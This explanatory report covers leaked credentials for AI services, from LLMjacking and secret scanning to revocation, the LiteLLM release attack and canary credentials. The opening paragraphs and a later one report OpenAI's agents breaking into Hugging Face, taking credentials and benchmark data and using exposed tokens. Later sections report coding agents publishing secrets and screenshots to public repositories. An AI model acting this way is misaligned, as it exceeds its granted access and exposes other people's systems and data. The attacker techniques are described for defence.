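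Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals and flagged the compromise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had touched, and began replacing others as a precaution. OpenAI linked its agents to the incident only on 20 July, a week after the activity ended. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that the company had already replaced two of them.

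The response could have been faster. About two thirds of the agents' actions fell on 11 and 12 July, a Saturday and Sunday, according to daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they didn't reach staff that quickly that weekend.

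The agents also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI said in July that they used publicly exposed credentials and only read from two of the accounts. They used another for storage and the fourth to relay their traffic. The relay was probably the account on the cloud platform Modal, and if so, that access hardly counts as a credential leak. Modal's technology chief said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the customer had left open an interface that let anyone on the internet run code.

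### What thieves usually do with AI credentials

Criminals who steal AI credentials mostly seem to want computing power. LLMjacking pays quickly because thieves can sell access to a victim's models as soon as they have a working key, without copying anything or finding a buyer for a particular company's secrets.

The most recent figures come from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report by Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant. Single incidents led to more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). Mandiant investigated these cases for victims in finance, retail, technology and transport, across several cloud and model providers (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). Companies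 don't usually call in outside investigators over a small bill, so these are likely to be the expensive cases. They show how bad LLMjacking can get but not what a typical victim loses. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells cloud services and incident response.

Mandiant describes a market in which some criminals break in and others run gateways that pool stolen access and resell it. Those who break in start with an AI key, a cloud credential, a GitHub token or a hijacked login session, then try to gain more permissions and find more credentials. An intruder after model weights would take the same early steps.

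Sysdig, a cloud security firm, documented the practice in 2024. Thieves took cloud credentials from systems they had broken into and checked which models each credential could run. On 11 July 2024 Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests, about one a second, to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, according to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*. By then thieves had also begun switching on models that the account's owner had never activated, so a company could get a large bill for a service it didn't use.

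Sysdig also put the cost of an attack at over $100,000 a day, similar to Google's figure from two years later. Comparing the two figures can't show whether losses have grown, because CyberInsider presents Sysdig's as a potential cost with the most expensive models of the time, while Google's Mandiant reported charges that victims had incurred.

Pillar Security, which also sells protection for AI systems, measured attempted attacks by setting up honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract attackers. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) reports that Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. The attackers were looking for AI services that their owners had left open, so many of them may not have needed a stolen credential. A decoy that offers free use of a model will also mostly attract people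 who want exactly that. The decoys held no valuable weights or customer data, so Pillar couldn't measure how many attackers would have taken them.

### Rare, or seldom noticed?

None of the cases in the table establishes that anyone took frontier weights, those of the most capable models, through a leaked credential.

| Case | Highest grade established | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage token, 2023 | Tested, for 38 terabytes of files | Whether anyone else used it |
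| The hub token Wiz found, 2025 | Tested, for about 1,000 private models | Whether anyone else used it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Copied, for victims' credentials | How many of them intruders have used |
| Mercor, 2026 | Probably used | Whether the data on offer are genuine |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Exploited, for credentials; copied, for code and benchmark data | Whether the agents used any stolen solutions |
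| Fireworks, October 2026 | Used, for customers' incomplete models | Whether anyone copied them |
| Cursor, October 2026 | Exploited, for credentials in agent traces | Whose credentials they were |

One explanation is that criminals rarely try to steal models. Weights are large, a thief has to find a buyer who can run them, and selling computing power is easier. When stolen material surfaces, as it did five months after the LiteLLM attack, it is mostly credentials. The Hugging Face agents took data because they had an unusual goal that required those data.

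The other explanation is that people steal models and data more often than anyone notices. LLMjacking produces a bill, so the victim eventually finds out. Copying a dataset leaves the original in place and may add only a small charge for data transfer. Even if thieves did both equally often, most recorded cases would be LLMjacking.

The Hugging Face case partly supports this second explanation. Its investigators could reconstruct so much because they recovered the agents' own logs from the machine the agents used as a base. Intelliway reports that this work found four times as many exposed secrets as the first scan. Few victims will have the intruder's logs, so many probably have something like the first scan and believe it is complete.

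OpenAI's report also describes how, in May 2026, the company's agents found six publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens during unrelated research and used them to create a repository. The public learned of this because OpenAI investigated its own agents and published the results, which an ordinary thief would not do.

Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Uber's losses became public partly through notices to US states about people's driving licences, but a company that loses only its own model weights may not have to notify anyone. By 1 April, a week after the LiteLLM attack, SANS knew of one victim that had come forward, while CloudSEK later counted more than 2,500. The gap overstates how many victims kept quiet, since many of the 2,500 may have replaced their keys before anyone used them, and others may have come forward later. Even so, the early public reports greatly understated how many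 companies had reason to check whether they were affected.

The right explanation probably depends on the thief. Criminals who sell what they steal for a living have to advertise, so if they often stole models, some would have an incentive to offer them publicly. A rival developer or a government that wanted a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The public cases therefore give some support to the view that criminals seldom steal models for resale, but they provide very little evidence about thieves who want models for their own use.

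The two kinds of theft can also start from the same stolen key. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that victims paid for most of that ten-day campaign, presumably because the attackers ran their AI tools on stolen accounts. A company that receives an unexplained AI bill knows that somebody has used one of its credentials. It should check what else that credential could read, because the thief may have done the same.

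## Finding exposed credentials

A company gets an unexplained AI bill only after a thief has used its key. To find an exposed key sooner, the company has to search all the places where its staff and programs leave copies. Strangers and AI agents, such as OpenAI's, also search the places that are public.

### Where to search

The current version of the company's code is the easiest place to start, because nearly every scanner can read it. Searching the version history takes longer. Git, the system most teams use to track changes to code, stores each set of changes as a commit and keeps the old ones. A key that an engineer deletes from a script therefore remains in earlier commits, so the search has to cover every commit, including those on branches that nobody has touched for years.

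The next place to search is deleted forks. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, and its commits can stay available on GitHub after the owner deletes the fork. The Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models was in a deleted fork, so a scan of the company's existing repositories would have missed it.

Automated build jobs write logs, and a job that fails may print its settings, including keys, to the log. The notebooks data scientists use save the code's output along with the code. An engineer can load a key safely from a password vault, print it once to check it, and save it in the notebook without noticing.

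Container images, such as LiteLLM's Docker image, consist of layers. If a later layer deletes a file, the earlier layer still contains it. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection tools, downloaded images from registries that their owners had left open to the internet. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports secrets in 18% of these images, compared with 12% of the code repositories on similarly exposed GitLab servers. About 60% of the cloud credentials in the images still worked. Leaving a registry open is already a serious mistake, so more careful teams probably leave fewer secrets in their images.

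Agents' configuration files can also expose credentials. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from late 2024, and each connection may need a key. In 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked when it checked. It partly blames official set-up guides that show users how to put the key directly in the file.

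Chat and ticket systems need a separate search because they mostly hold different secrets from the code. Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside companies in 2025, 28% involved only tools such as Slack and Jira, 68% involved only code, and 4% involved both. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, against 43.7% of those in code, possibly because people often paste a key into a chat when something important has broken.

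Employees' personal repositories come last only because they are awkward to search. They are often public, so a key in one is more urgent than the same key in a private ticket.

Whoever finds one copy of a key should look for others. GitGuardian examined data that malware called Shai-Hulud 2 had stolen from 6,943 machines, most of them automated build machines. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

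### Wiz's search of the AI 50

In 2025 Wiz searched these less obvious places for leaks from the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, and reported that 65% had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. Wiz left out "the few" companies with no GitHub presence, without saying how many, so SecurityWeek describes the figure as a share of firms with a GitHub footprint. The number of companies with leaks was probably about 30, since 65% matches 30 of 46, 31 of 48 or 32 of 49, but no whole number out of 50.

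One leak by one employee was enough to put a company in that group. Wiz searched full histories, deleted forks, build logs and gists (short files that people share on GitHub). It also searched the public repositories of people who seemed to work for the companies, based on signs such as contributions to company code. Wiz found a leak at a company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, but found none at a company with 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz did not search a comparison group, so the study can't show whether AI companies leak more than other companies.

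A company that runs this search on itself has the advantage of knowing who its employees are. It can also help outsiders report what they find. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no response, and many companies had no official channel for receiving them. When GitGuardian emailed 600 organisations about leaked private keys, fewer than 10% responded.

### What coding agents save and publish

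Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it may save the whole command, including any password in it, as a rule in a settings file in the project folder. Many teams would not think to search this file. The security firm Apiiro published a study of it in November 2026.

Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). In half of the affected repositories, the file had been there for at least 217 days. Apiiro also searched older versions, a related settings file that teams share on purpose, and stored agent transcripts. This brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, as Smith reports in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539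 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026). Of these, 734 were in old versions of the file but no longer in the current one.

Apiiro counted a value if it matched a provider's key format or appeared with the address of a public server, but did not try any of the credentials. Nearly all of these secrets are therefore only "exposed" on the five-grade scale, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

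Claude Code tries to keep the file private by adding it to a list of files that Git ignores on the user's computer. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) points out that this list is not copied with the repository, so Git may not ignore the file on another computer. The list also has no effect on a file that someone has already committed.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said that people had "manually created and checked in" the leaked files. Apiiro traced 1,105 of the repositories, and in 539 of them a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file. This suggests the agent often commits the file itself, but a co-author line doesn't show who decided to include it. Cherny said Anthropic was looking into prevention, possibly including basic secret scanning. A user had reported the problem in August 2025, and a bot closed the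 report after 60 days without activity.

The files accumulate secrets with use. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. A team with hundreds of projects can therefore search the largest files first. Developers can keep new secrets out of the files by writing commands that refer to a stored variable instead of containing the password.

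The same file also leaks through published software. Another security firm, Lakera, checked about 46,500 packages on npm, a public catalogue of JavaScript code, and found the settings file in 428 of them. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of the files, or one in 13, contained live credentials.

Agents have published screenshots as well. *PixelLeak*, a study by the security company Glow, found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. Heaton explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (2026) that developers had asked their agents for before-and-after pictures. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images, so the agents created public repositories to hold them. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username,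 where a scan of the company's account would miss it. Most secret scanners would also miss a key in a screenshot, because they read only text.

Even a complete search of GitHub would not find every copy of an exposed credential. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes a researcher who found xAI's Grok Build agent uploading whole repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had planted a fake key and password in a configuration file, and both appeared unredacted in the upload.

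### How scanners recognise a secret

Many providers give their keys a fixed prefix and length, and some add a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest. A scanner with rules for these formats can recognise the keys with very few false alarms. But it misses passwords, which have no standard format, and keys from providers it has no rules for. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025, and cites them as an example of protection lagging behind new providers. Wiz lists Weights & Biases, Groq and Perplexity among the services whose keys traditional scanners often miss. An AI team should test its scanner with a dummy key for each service the team uses.

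For keys without a known format, a scanner can measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of character i. A long random string of hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f) scores close to 4 bits per character, but so does a file's fingerprint, which is harmless and very common in code. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, and eight random characters can score at most 3, so entropy barely separates a short random password from an ordinary word.

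A machine-learned classifier also uses the context, such as the type of file and the surrounding code. It can catch a plain-looking password in a line that opens a database and ignore a file's fingerprint, but it may also ignore a real key that looks like an example. GitGuardian accepts a small risk of this in its filter, and reports a precision of about 99% in internal tests. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so it doesn't measure how many secrets the filter misses.

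Finally, a scanner can try the credential on the service that issued it. If the credential works, the alarm is almost certainly real. A credential the scanner can't confirm may still be dangerous, because the scanner may have no test for that provider or be unable to reach a database on the company's private network. GitGuardian estimates that teams that deal only with confirmed credentials miss 46% of the critical ones. The exact percentage deserves some caution because GitGuardian sells the risk scores used to determine which credentials are critical.

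Apiiro ran two widely used open-source scanners on the 1,122 files that contained secrets, and each missed many of them. Gitleaks flagged 564 files (50%) and TruffleHog 643 (57%), according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Together they flagged 907 (81%) and missed 215, but both flagged only 300. The scanners had trouble with passwords typed inside commands, because such passwords look like ordinary words. Apiiro sells security software and chose a kind of file that suits its argument, so the scanners probably do better on ordinary code.

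### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a scanner checks a million strings, of which 100 are real secrets. It detects 95% of the secrets and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other strings. That produces 95 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,900), so only about one alarm in 12 is real, even though the scanner correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless strings.

Reducing false alarms would help the person who reads the alarms far more than catching more secrets would. A scanner that caught all 100 secrets instead of 95 would still raise 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would leave 95 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms would be real.

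The ratio also improves where secrets are more common. If the million strings contained 1,000 secrets, the original scanner would find 950 of them and raise about the same number of false alarms as before. This is a good reason to scan large agent settings files early.

A live check can put the most urgent alarms first. The team still has to review the rest, because they include real secrets that the scanner couldn't test.

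### How many secrets leak

GitGuardian scans public commits on GitHub with format detectors and classifiers. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in 2024. It reprocessed its data back to 2021 with its latest false-alarm filter, so the new filter shouldn't account for the increase. The total includes secrets with a distinctive format that GitGuardian didn't test, so it isn't a count of working keys.

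About 1.28 million of the secrets were for AI services, up 81% in a year. Some of that growth may come from better labelling, because GitGuardian added many AI-specific detectors in 2025 that can identify keys it would previously have labelled generic.

People are leaking more secrets mainly because they are publishing much more code. Public commits grew by about 43%, while the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

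Secrets are more common in private code. GitGuardian found at least one in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It thinks developers take less care when they don't expect strangers to see their work. That may be true, but public GitHub also has many exercises and small experiments that never needed a key, while internal code usually has to connect to real systems. An intruder who gets into a company's private code therefore has a good chance of finding another credential there.

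### Do AI tools leak more, or do newer developers?

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of the commits Claude Code co-authored in 2025 leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. These figures are probably secrets per 100 commits rather than shares of commits, because 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is also 1.5%. A commit with ten keys would then count ten times.

The 3.2% doesn't fit the study's own monthly figures either, which peak in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. The finding that Claude Code's rate was roughly double is better supported, because its commits made up 0.4% of the commits GitGuardian scanned and 0.9% of the leaks.

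The gap had also closed by December 2025, when Claude Code's rate was 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working without it. A claim in late 2026 that the tool doubles the risk would rest on evidence from its first year.

It is hard to tell whether the tool or its users caused the gap. The number of active developers on GitHub grew by a third in 2025, and many newcomers use AI from the start. Leaked keys for Supabase, a database service popular in AI projects, rose by 992%. These figures are consistent with inexperienced people building applications without knowing how to store a key. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap simply as a failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and publish.

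The leak rate later fell, which is some evidence against inexperience as the main cause. Claude Code's monthly commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, and the later users were presumably less expert on average, so the rate should have kept rising. GitGuardian links the improvement to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had peaked in August, so something else probably contributed.

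Larger commits may also be part of the answer. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as other commits, so its leak rate per line may have been close to normal. GitGuardian is inconsistent about what happened next, saying both that the sizes evened out by the end of the year and that Claude Code's commits remained larger.

GitGuardian's data don't settle the question, because the company did not compare the same developers' commits with and without the tool. It also identifies Claude Code's work by a co-author line, so it counts any assisted commit without that line as human.

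Apiiro's evidence about the tool is more direct, because Claude Code itself wrote the passwords into the settings file. Even an experienced developer who never puts a key in code could leak one this way. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents, and Claude Code was the only one it confirmed to save full commands to a project file by default. Anthropic could fix that without developers having to change their behavior.

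### Blocking a commit or scanning afterwards

A scanner on a developer's computer can stop a commit that contains a secret before Git records it. The hosting service can also refuse an upload that contains one, which GitHub calls push protection. Either way, the secret doesn't reach other people's copies of the code, and the team may not have to replace it. If a scanner finds the secret only after publication, forks and clones may already contain it, and the company has to assume that someone has copied it.

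However, every false alarm from a blocking scanner interrupts someone's work. With the 0.1% rate in the example, a commit of 1,000 harmless strings would trigger one false alarm on average, and developers would soon get used to overriding the scanner. At one false alarm per million strings, only about one in a thousand commits of that size would trigger one. In practice, keeping the rate that low means blocking mainly on known formats and letting most passwords through.

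GitHub's push protection has similar limits. GitGuardian thinks the feature has helped keep the number of secrets per repository stable by catching some of the most common credentials, but says it is much more likely to miss keys from newer vendors.

A scan after the commit can use slower and less precise methods because nobody is waiting for it to finish. The company can rerun it over the whole commit history whenever it adds a new credential format to the scanner. It can also scan chats, tickets and container images, which a check on commits doesn't cover.

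A company needs both. It should block known credential formats, including the format of any keys it issues itself, since Wiz found that many AI companies leak their own. Developers can usually switch off a check that runs on their own computers, so the hosting service should enforce the block as well. The company's settings on that service don't cover employees' personal repositories, so it still has to scan those from outside.

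A published key can keep working for years after it is found. GitGuardian emailed 2.5 million alerts to people who had leaked secrets in 2025, yet more than 64% of the leaked credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

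## Revoking a leaked credential and detecting its use

Thieves act much faster than most owners. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), describes intruders who stole 53 decoy AWS credentials from a group of honeypots over six days and tried to run AI models with each one within ten seconds of stealing it. Nobody can answer an alert that quickly, so some thieves will always get a first try, but the owner can still control how long the credential works after that.

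### The order of work

The owner of an exposed credential should take these steps in order:

1. Revoke the credential at the service that issued it, then try it to make sure it fails. If the service offers a choice, deactivating a key is better than deleting it, because staff can switch it back on if something essential breaks.
2. Preserve the logs, going back to the day the credential leaked rather than the day somebody noticed. Services often delete logs after a fixed period, and an intruder with enough access may delete them sooner. Few people should be able to read the copies, because logs can contain credentials too. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that a bug could write API keys in plain text to its spending logs.
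3. List what the credential opened. This means working out its reach from the files as they were while the credential worked, including any that somebody has since deleted.
4. Look for use that the owner can't account for, in the logs of every system on the list.
5. Revoke every credential stored in those systems, along with any that the intruder created. A temporary credential that a thief obtained with a stolen key may keep working after the owner revokes the key, so it needs separate attention.
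6. Notify the people whose data or credentials were in those systems, and the services that issued the credentials. The notice should name the credentials and the dates, because the recipients will have to go through the same steps.

Searching the logs can take weeks, and the company shouldn't wait for the result before revoking the other credentials.

People often only delete the exposed file, but copies of the credential may remain in forks, earlier commits or a thief's collection, and the owner cannot find them all. Revoking the credential makes every copy useless because the issuing service then rejects it.

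Revoking a key immediately can break programs that still use it. Many services let an account have two keys at once, so a team can create a new key, move its programs to it and then revoke the old one. That works well for routine rotation, but it is too slow for a key that strangers can read, unless the team can finish within minutes. If the key is on public GitHub and opens private models or customer data, a short outage is nearly always less harmful than leaving the key active. Keeping both keys active for a few hours is reasonable if the old one has appeared only in an internal chat.

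Some companies have accepted a lot of disruption to contain a possible leak. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the hosting company Railway paused all deployments in October after an intruder may have read customers' environment variables. Railway also told every customer to replace all of their variables.

Revoking one credential can also warn an intruder who has several, and they may respond by deleting logs, creating new keys or speeding up. This may have happened to Cursor, if the tampering with its marketplace came after it had deactivated Fireworks' key. A team facing such an intruder may do better to spend a few hours saving logs and listing the intruder's other credentials, then revoke everything at once. The delay is justified only if the team can watch the intruder closely enough to step in when they start copying data or changing software. If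 a key has leaked but there is no sign of an intruder, the team has no reason to wait.

### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

In March 2026, malware stole keys from LiteLLM's users. LiteLLM was attacked again in October, and this attack started with a key that the project itself had published. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the project's own analysis of the cause.

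On 27 May somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key. Revoking it that day would have prevented everything that followed.

The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the platform and take a GitHub token. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had all the owner's rights, so the attacker now controlled every repository. If LiteLLM had given the platform a separate account that could only propose changes to a few repositories, the attack would probably have ended there. Two-factor login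 didn't help, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the owner has passed the second check and doesn't repeat that check, even for sensitive actions.

The attacker then added code to internal repositories that made automated jobs send out the secrets they could access. These included similar tokens from two engineers and tokens for other internal systems, where the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI providers. LiteLLM could have withheld secrets from jobs running unreviewed code, but someone with the owner's rights might have been able to reverse that. An alert on the owner's token would have been harder to get around, provided it went to a system outside GitHub. The attacker had the token for 11 days before the malicious release, so there was time to act on an alert.

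Next the attacker tried to make the release system build from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable them. LiteLLM could have stopped the attack here if disabling the rules had paused all releases until a person confirmed the rule change through a separate channel.

A release also normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed this requirement to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it. Keeping the requirement would have forced the attacker to do something more conspicuous, but Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token was enough to remove that requirement too.

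The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM found out shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI copy was frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because staff had to wake the people with access to that registry.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the LiteLLM release in the roughly two hours it was on PyPI, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). There were probably fewer victims, because automated builds can download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could access. The release had been off PyPI for almost three hours by then, so anyone who had installed it needed to revoke their AWS keys that day. Users could have avoided the problem by waiting a day or two before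 installing any new version.

LiteLLM responded by removing every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account. It assumed that the attacker had copied every credential and began revoking them all. It also replaced the key for signing its Docker images. In November, it switched to a signing method with no stored key, so there is no longer a long-lived signing key to steal.

### Why leaked credentials stay valid

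LiteLLM's missed revocation seems ordinary. More than 64% of the valid credentials GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. If owners revoked them at a steady rate over those roughly three and a half years, they revoked about 12% of the remaining credentials each year. At that rate, it would take more than five years to revoke half of them.

Owners probably don't revoke leaked credentials at a steady rate. Those who revoke them most likely do so within days, and many others never do. The sample excludes credentials that owners revoked before GitGuardian first tried them, so the share of all leaked credentials that last this long must be lower than 64%. Some of the credentials that still work may only open abandoned test accounts.

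Revocation can stall even when people know about the leak. LiteLLM's staff had the master key on a list, but evidently nobody checked that it had stopped working. They would have caught this under a rule that a leak counts as unresolved until someone has tried the old key and seen it fail.

Companies also lose track of which credentials exist. Zeabur, a small hosting company, replaced its credentials after a breach in August 2026 but missed its administrator tokens, which had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. In October an intruder used Zeabur's leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts. Heaton reports that Zeabur will close by the end of the year.

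In other cases the warning goes to an engineer who has left, or who can't revoke the key because another team administers the account. A team may also leave a key alone because nobody knows which programs need it. The issuing service can often help by showing when somebody last used the key. Short-lived credentials avoid most of these difficulties because they expire automatically.

### Signs that a thief is using a credential

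A stolen credential looks the same as the original, so a defender has to look for a change in how someone is using it.

| Sign | What a thief may be doing | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from an unfamiliar location | Using a copy on a rented server | A program has moved, or an employee is travelling |
| First use of a permission | Testing what the credential allows | A new feature |
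| A burst of refused requests | Testing what the credential allows | A badly configured program |
| Listing the available models | Looking for AI access to use or sell | A developer setting up a tool |
| Bulk reads | Copying a dataset or weights | A training job or a backup |
| New users or keys | Preparing to stay after revocation | New staff |

The location a request comes from is a weak sign of misuse if the company treats all the big cloud providers as familiar. The honeypot post on ai.rud.is (2026) describes one group that stole a credential and used it from the same cloud machine in Tokyo. A separate group, working from AWS's own servers, made 34 requests in one second about limits on sending email and text messages, presumably to send spam. Checking requests against a list of the company's own network addresses would have flagged both groups.

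Nearly all of those requests failed because the decoys had no useful permissions. The exception was a harmless AWS query that returns the identity a credential belongs to. Thieves use it to check that a key works. A defender who logs only successful requests would see that query and miss the rest, so the logs need to include failed requests.

For an AI company, a request to list available models is a particularly useful sign that a credential has been stolen. The LiteLLM attacker made such requests with stolen AWS credentials, and so did the LLMjacking thieves that Sysdig described in 2024. Nobody should need to list models with a storage key that has only ever been used to save training logs.

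Bulk reads are harder to judge. A training job may read a whole dataset every night, so a single limit for all credentials would either flag the job or be too high to catch a thief. Comparing each credential's activity with its own history makes more sense. If a hub token has been used to download one model a week for a year, 50 model downloads in an hour should raise an alarm.

Any one of these signs will produce false alarms, but a combination will produce far fewer. Suppose a company watches 200 credentials, and each shows an unfamiliar location on 1% of days for innocent reasons. That makes two false alarms a day. If first use of a permission is just as common and independent of location, each credential will show both signs on 0.01% of days, or one false alarm every 50 days across all 200. In practice the signs aren't independent, because moving a program to a new cloud can cause both,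 so the company should expect more false alarms than that.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential avoids most of this guesswork. It is a decoy that no legitimate program needs, so an attempt to use it almost always means someone has accessed the place where the company put it. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the broader idea of the honeytoken, which also covers fake accounts, files and database records. Juels and Rivest later applied it to stolen password lists by adding decoy passwords that raise an alarm when someone logs in with one.

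To make a canary, a company can create a real key for an empty cloud account, give it no useful permissions and log every request made with it. Each hiding place should have its own canary, so that an alarm shows which place the intruder read. An AI company might put one in its stored agent traces, one beside its checkpoints and one among the environment variables of its evaluation jobs. If Cursor had put canaries in the traces it shared with Fireworks, they might have alerted it when the attacker began trying credentials, before the attack reached the marketplace.

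The company has to exclude canary credentials from its own secret scanner, because a scanner that tests whether credentials work will set off the alarm.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching an intruder. If there are m real credentials and k canaries, and the intruder picks one of them at random, the chance is k/(m + k) × (1 − β), where β is the chance that the alarm fails. With nine real credentials and one canary, the chance of catching the intruder is at most 10%.

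Intruders often try more than one credential. The intruder at the AI hosting company Together AI tried five canaries, which are decoy credentials. If an intruder picks n different credentials at random from m real ones and k canaries, the chance of trying at least one canary is 1 − C(m, n)/C(m + k, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Five tries give a 50% chance with one canary among ten credentials, and 84% with three among twelve. A program that tries every credential is certain to try a canary.

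These figures assume that the intruder can't tell canaries from real credentials. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* warns that canaries made from a template may have the wrong prefix, length or checksum. It therefore generates canaries from a statistical model of which characters follow each other in real credentials, and adds random noise to the model. The noise limits what the model reveals about the real credentials, but doesn't guarantee that an intruder can't recognise the canaries.

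A canary can be a genuine key for an empty account, which has the right format because the provider issued it. An intruder may still ignore it if a running program clearly uses a different key, so the canary also needs a believable name and setting. *PHANTOM* tailors decoys to the organisation to make them believable.

By the time a canary raises the alarm, the intruder has already read the place where it was stored, so the company should treat the alarm as an incident and start by revoking the real credentials stored there. It can automate part of the response. *Optional Traps* (2026), a laboratory study of AI agents as attackers, places a canary where a careless server would have leaked a real key, and any caller that uses the canary is blocked for 15 minutes. Such a block is unlikely to interrupt legitimate work. However, hrbrmstr's intruders rotated through six machines, and a thief with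 that many could continue from another one.

### Dragos's two million prompts

The security firm Dragos used canaries to find out who reads the prompts that customers send to AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos put canaries in about two million prompts and found breaches at three providers, all of which were unaware until Dragos told them.

Each prompt contained its own web link and decoy credentials, including AWS keys for empty accounts. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the study ran from July to November 2026. When somebody used a decoy credential, Dragos could identify the prompt it came from, along with the model, the router (a service that forwards requests to other companies) and the privacy setting. The team also included image links and deliberately faulty requests, which revealed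 some of the systems a prompt passed through. It traced about 2,000 routes this way, several hundred of which included a system it couldn't identify.

The study needed many prompts because a thief may copy only some of the traffic. If an intruder copies everything for one hour a day and tries every key, a canary sent at a random time has about a 4% chance of catching them. A hundred canaries sent at independent random times would have about a 99% chance.

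In the largest breach, Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and the intruder took all of them. Within hours, somebody tested some of the keys, then listed storage folders, searched for more secrets, and tried to switch on AI models and create new users. These actions include most of the signs in the table and generated tens of thousands of requests. The stolen prompts reach "exploited" on the five-grade scale, although the accounts contained nothing to steal.

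Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived. If so, Zero Data Retention, a promise not to store prompts after processing them, could not have protected the keys. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches had that setting. Somebody used secrets from two of the providers almost immediately from the same rented server, which suggests that one intruder was inside both.

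Dragos also found people reading prompts without breaking in. On an open marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers recorded what customers sent. According to KBY Technologies, one person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server with them.

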